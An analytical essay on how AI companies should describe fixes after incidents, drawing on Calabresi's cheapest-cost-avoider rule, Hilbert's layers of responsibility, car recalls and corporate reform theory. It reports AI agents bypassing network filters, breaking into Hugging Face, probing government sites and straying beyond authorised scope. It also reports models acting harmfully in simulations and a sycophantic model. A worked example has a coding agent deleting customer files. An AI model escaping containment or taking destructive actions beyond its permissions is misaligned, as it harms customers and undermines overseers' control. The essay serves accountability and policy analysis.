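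Another failure followed on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use that gave its most capable models access to tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer.

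The September incident seems much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, because it involved sending queries to a chatbot rather than breaking into a company. But it was the same kind of failure, since effective isolation from the internet would have prevented both. It therefore counts against any claim that OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, whether through better containment or better training. OpenAI had reason to expect such a failure, but judging whether the company was to blame would require knowing how much of its August plan was in place for that run.

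Anthropic's newest evidence comes from simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The reduction is large, but if Anthropic announced on this basis that Claude had learned its lesson, the claim would contradict its own tests.

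Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, but this time it held a model back because of a finding about how the model tended to behave.

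## Which description keeps the duty with those who can prevent a repeat

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without involving anyone else because no customer was using it yet. Once a model is in use, several parties can usually help prevent another failure, and each would rather somebody else paid for it. We therefore need a rule for deciding which party has the duty to act before we can judge a description of a fix.

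In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the total cost of accidents, including the cost of avoiding them. The burden should therefore fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whom he called the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose a coding agent would destroy $100,000 worth of files a year across 2,000 customers. Each customer could keep an extra copy for $40 a year, or $80,000 in total. The developer could instead spend $10,000 to limit what the agent deletes. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, because it can protect everyone for an eighth of the price.

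A commenter on *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the cheapest preventer will more often be the victim, who is closer to the harm. One customer's $40 is less than the developer's $10,000, but it protects only that customer. The objection works better for precautions that only the victim can take. For example, a business that gave the agent a password it didn't need can withdraw the password in a minute.

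The party that can prevent a repeat will do so only if it knows of the danger. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the rule by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. A customer who has never heard that the agent destroys data can't make the comparison, so a company that describes a fix well can help other people protect themselves. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue adds that the party must be "deterrable", meaning that the prospect of paying would change its behavior. He argues that consumers are not deterrable, partly because of cognitive biases, and would make manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries from AI regardless of fault. His proposal doesn't cover lost files, but his requirement is useful here because a model has no money and so can't be deterred by the prospect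 of paying.

The party that caused a harm is often not the one best able to prevent a repeat. Hijackers were to blame for the dozens of American hijackings a year in the early days of the crime. But Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that compulsory passenger screening, which began in 1973, nearly ended them.

### Four tests

After an incident, people outside the company need answers to four questions before they can work out who should act:

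1. What caused the failure?
2. Who could have changed each cause?
3. What has the company changed?
4. How could an outsider tell if it happened again?

The first answer gives the causes, which are needed to list the possible precautions. The second identifies the people who could take those precautions, and the third shows which ones remain. The fourth matters because an easy fix that does nothing may otherwise look the same as one that works.

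Calabresi's rule is meant for courts and lawmakers deciding who should bear a cost. Using it to judge a company's announcement is an extension, because even a well-written announcement doesn't make anybody pay. But customers and other deployers learn about most failures from what the company publishes, and they can't take precautions against a cause they don't know about.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI development is so opaque that it is difficult or impossible to assess whether the safety measures companies claim to take reduce the main risks, and proposes audits and greater transparency. Public tests can help in the meantime. Hilbert cites one, the KORA benchmark for child safety, on which GPT-4o scored 8 per cent for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation. GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent, but its successor, GPT-5.4, scored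 77. Someone told only that OpenAI had fixed the problem in GPT-5.2 would not know about the decline.

### Who could act on each cause

Hilbert, who studies communication at the University of California, Davis, divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers of human choice. Somebody chooses what the system should optimise, somebody trains it, somebody deploys it, a user instructs it, and somebody has to maintain it afterwards. The table applies these layers to the agent that deleted a customer's files.

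| Layer | Cause of the deletion | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Rewards for finished tasks, with no penalty for lost data | The developer |
| Training | Too little practice in stopping to ask | The developer |
| Deployment | Permission to delete anything the customer could; no copies | The company running the service |
| User instructions | A request to make a program pass its tests, on a full disk | The customer |
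| Continuing care | None yet, but ignoring this complaint could cause another deletion | Whoever receives the reports |

In the example, one company fills four of the five rows, but for the PocketOS deletion the rows would be split among four companies. A reader couldn't tell from "the AI deleted it" which of them should act.

Hilbert would divide legal responsibility by asking whose conduct a choice counts as, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the harm it accounts for. A party whose intentions were closer to the particular result would bear more responsibility. This can give a different answer from Calabresi's rule. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to hurt a neighbour has a very specific intention, but the company may be able to block a thousand such requests more cheaply than anyone can deter a thousand users. Hilbert partly allows for this by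 keeping the company liable if its safeguards were inadequate.

The table in his paper assigns the continuing care layer to users, consumers and operators but omits developers, although he writes elsewhere that companies must monitor and respond to harm after release. The omission matters because a customer sees only their own incident, while the developer may have reports from hundreds of customers. Developers of freely downloadable models have less control. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme, based on medieval animal law, that compares low-risk models without an owner to wild foxes, which people tolerated but could hardly control. The original developer can't retrain every copy of such a model but can still warn the people who run them.

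Hilbert also discloses an interest, as he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. His scheme is a useful overview even for someone who doubts that companies should pay as much as he thinks.

Four kinds of description might help readers use such a map. One uses only repair language, and another uses only reform language. A third applies reform language to the company instead of the model. The fourth describes both the model's disposition and the decisions that produced and released it.

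| Description | Cause | Who could have changed it | What changed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | The faulty part or setting | Seldom included | Usually clear | Only if a regulator or auditor follows up |
| Reform only | The model's tendency, as a flaw of character | Left out | Vague | None |
| Reform of the company | Incentives and procedures | The company and its managers | Clear, for procedures | A monitor, if the findings are public |
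| Two-part statement | The tendency and the decisions behind it | Included | Clear | Only if the company offers one |

### What a recall adds to a repair

Car recalls are the strongest argument for repair language, because they place duties on the carmaker without requiring anyone to blame the car. When an American carmaker decides its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It has to describe the defect, the events that led to its decision and the remedy. It must also notify owners, generally repair the cars free of charge, and report how many it has repaired.

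The system can also cover software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update to strengthen the controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. The following April, after crashes in cars that had received the update, the agency opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, as the fourth test requires.

Calling a fix a "recall" doesn't create these duties. Hilbert points out that bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart can evaluate a model but can't order a recall. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, which was about as close to a recall as an AI company has come, it decided for itself when to act and how much to publish.

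Repair language also encourages a company to look for a broken part, even when the trouble lies in how the whole system behaves. One example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated in 1993. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch. It changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The manufacturer had described the cause and the repair in precise technical language, but it was wrong about the cause. More patients received overdoses in Texas and Washington State, where software errors turned out to be responsible.

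A company can misdiagnose a failure in any vocabulary, but one that thinks only in terms of parts is less likely to test for a general tendency. Anthropic's first account of its breaches had this weakness, attributing them mainly to an open internet connection.

### What reform language can and can't tell people

Other businesses can at least learn about the tendency from reform language, whereas repair language omits it. The announcement is also easy to understand, and customers can hold the company to its promise about how the agent will behave.

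Noh, a researcher whose work BetaNews covers in *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, argues that programmers, users and AI agents should all share the duty to correct errors and prevent their recurrence. An agent can help by stopping when it is unsure and reporting what it has done, but developers have to train it to do this, and somebody has to read the reports. If we give the agent a share of the duty, we still have to decide who pays for its part.

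Reform language fails the second test because it leaves out the people who can prevent a repeat. *Product liability*, a DT Next editorial, complains that AI companies sound like parents who regret their teenagers' behaviour while disclaiming responsibility for it. Hilbert uses the same comparison but holds the parents responsible. He argues that they may not have intended what their child did, but they should know the child's tendencies before handing over a credit card. The comparison with parents is therefore harmless as long as it includes the parents' responsibility.

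It also fails the third test, since "it has learned" could refer to ten examples or ten thousand. The claim that an agent now "respects" customers' data is worse, because it suggests that the agent has adopted a principle. An article on AIhub distinguishes a system's capacity to act by itself from autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to live by moral principles one has thought about and endorsed. It argues that no current AI system has Kantian autonomy. A company can report how often the agent still deletes files without taking a position on whether it has that kind of autonomy.

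### Reforming the company

A company is a much better candidate for reform than its model. In *Clockwork Corporations*, Diamantis (2018) argues that reform should be the main purpose of punishing companies that commit crimes. He defines a company's character as any feature that disposes its employees to behave in a certain way, which can include pay, procedures and workplace culture. A company that rewarded its staff for unpaid charitable work would, other things being equal, have a charitable disposition.

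Rehabilitation fell out of favour for human offenders partly because it did not seem to work, and partly because forcing a person to change their character violates their dignity. Diamantis thinks both objections are weaker when applied to a company. It has no dignity to violate, and outsiders can change its procedures more easily than they can change a person's mind. A judge could put the company on probation, order audits, have its managers replaced and appoint a monitor to oversee the changes.

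For the company with the deleted files, such a reform would probably start with the manager who could approve a release despite the testers' findings. A rule against launching with unresolved findings would have stopped this agent and might stop the next product too. OpenAI's new rule on when staff must pause activity after a serious alert is a reform of this kind, though OpenAI adopted it without a court order.

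Diamantis would also abolish corporate fines. In an earlier article, Diamantis (2017) argued that fines fall mostly on shareholders, employees and creditors who did nothing wrong. He adds in *Clockwork Corporations* that fines may lead companies to invest in hiding crimes instead of preventing them. Victims could still be compensated, because American courts can order a convicted company to pay restitution.

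Other legal scholars doubt that this is a new theory of punishment. In *Assessing Corporate Character as a Basis for Criminal Sentencing* (2019), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caulfield and Laufer object that Diamantis seems mainly interested in reducing future crime, which is the usual aim of deterrence. Hasnas (2018) admires the attempt but considers the project impossible. In his reply, Diamantis says that Hasnas saw the theory as regulation. That objection is serious for a theory of punishment but matters much less here, because regulation would be enough if it prevented another deletion.

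A bigger problem is that a company can announce its own rehabilitation as easily as its model's. "We have strengthened our culture of safety" is no more informative than "our agent has learned its lesson". Diamantis relies on courts and monitors to prevent this, but prosecutors have more often made private deals, dropping or postponing charges in return for promised reforms. He complains that these deals have left no public record of which reforms companies made or how many offended again. About half of the deals that defer prosecution provide for a monitor, according to research he cites, but the public can't learn much from a monitor who reports only to the prosecutor.

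Reforming the company also doesn't change the existing model. If another business already runs the agent with wide permissions, a better release procedure at the developer won't protect that business's files. The business needs to know about the model's tendency.

### When blame gets in the way

Safety engineers have long shared Diamantis's worry about concealment, and it raises a difficulty for the second test. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats an accident as a failure to control a whole system, which includes managers and regulators as well as machines. Investigators using her method ask what each part of the system was supposed to control, what the people there knew, and why their decisions made sense to them at the time. She argues that blame gets in the way because investigators tend to stop asking once they have someone to blame.

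Critics of reform language make much the same argument about blaming a model. Leveson's version is also a problem for their view, because a manager can be a convenient culprit too. A company might dismiss the person who approved the agent's release but keep the bonus scheme that rewarded them for launching on time.

Fear of blame also keeps people from reporting mistakes. Aviation has tried to deal with this through what safety specialists call a "just culture". Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the American regulator generally doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. European rules on aviation reporting protect staff whose decisions fitted their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations.

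AI companies depend on similar reports. OpenAI could write its account of the Hugging Face breach partly because it had records of the June alert and the advice that the test could continue. If the company had publicly named the staff who gave that advice, the next person on call might have been quicker to stop a test, or written less down. In the example, the testers who saw two deletions also have to believe that recording a third won't end their careers.

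These are good reasons to protect an employee who reports a problem, but they don't excuse the employer from answering to the people it harmed. Although pilots can report errors in confidence, the airline generally owes compensation up to a set limit, without proof of fault, if a passenger dies on an international flight. Compensation doesn't require a culprit either. Hilbert notes that the American vaccine compensation fund makes about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury.

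Besides compensation, the company owes an explanation. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) distinguishes between liability for an action, a duty of care, and an obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons. An internal review may help the company carry out its duty of care, but the customer with the missing files never sees the review, and no one has justified the company's conduct to them.

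A company can meet the second test by disclosing the decision and the role of whoever made it, without publishing a name. That is enough for outsiders to see what has to change. Whether a manager who overruled the testers deserves to lose their job is a separate question that depends on what the manager knew and what pressure they were under.

### A two-part statement

After the deletion, the company could write:

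> On Tuesday our coding agent deleted a customer's files to make room on a full disk. The model behind it tends to remove whatever blocks a task, including data that people need. This tendency came from our training, which rewarded finished tasks and did not penalise lost data. We let the agent delete anything the customer could, and we kept no copies. Our testers saw two similar deletions before launch, but the manager in charge of the release approved it anyway, and our rules allowed that. We have trained the model further to stop and ask, which makes such deletions less likely but may not prevent all of them. We have also limited the agent's deletions to its working folder, and we recommend a similar limit to anyone who runs this model elsewhere. An outside laboratory will test each new version for this behaviour and publish the results, and we will publish a count of the deletions that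 customers report.

The first paragraph describes the model as an agent, and the second still holds the company responsible. Gervais and Nay, whose white paper Lee and colleagues summarise, recommend a similar approach to civil liability. A court could examine how an AI system behaved to decide which people or companies should be held liable, rather than to hold the AI itself liable.

Deployers would gain most from the statement. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that under California's AB 316, a deployer can't blame the system's autonomy, even if the deployer had little insight into how the model worked. Such a deployer badly needs the developer to describe the model's tendencies.

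But a company could use the same disclosure to push the duty onto its customers. Hilbert compares a language model to a die that does damage whenever the same number comes up several times in a row. The maker doesn't choose the rolls, but it chose the number of sides and can work out the odds. He suggests that a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the person who rolls the die. By that reasoning, when another customer loses files, the developer could point to its advice to limit the agent's deletions. Calabresi's rule is better because it says a warning should shift the duty only if the customer can now prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer can. A business that has connected the model to its own payroll system may well be able to, but a customer using the developer's own service can't, because the developer sets the permissions there.

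The emphasis on the model may also be misplaced. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies*, critics of governing AI through the model argue that constraining it can hold back useful applications while doing little to prevent harm. Their argument probably applies in the example, since the limit on deletions is the cheaper and more dependable fix. The statement covers both fixes, so a reader can decide which to rely on.

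Few companies are likely to publish such a statement unless customers or regulators insist, because a claimant could use these admissions in court.

Even this statement leaves a good deal out. The company doesn't mention compensation, so the customer still doesn't know who will pay for the lost files. "Less likely" could mean one deletion in a hundred tasks or one in a million. The company doesn't explain why the manager approved the release, or say whether it has changed the rule that allowed it. It doesn't warn that files inside the working folder are still at risk. It admits that its rewards caused the problem, but doesn't say whether it will use the same rewards to train the next model.
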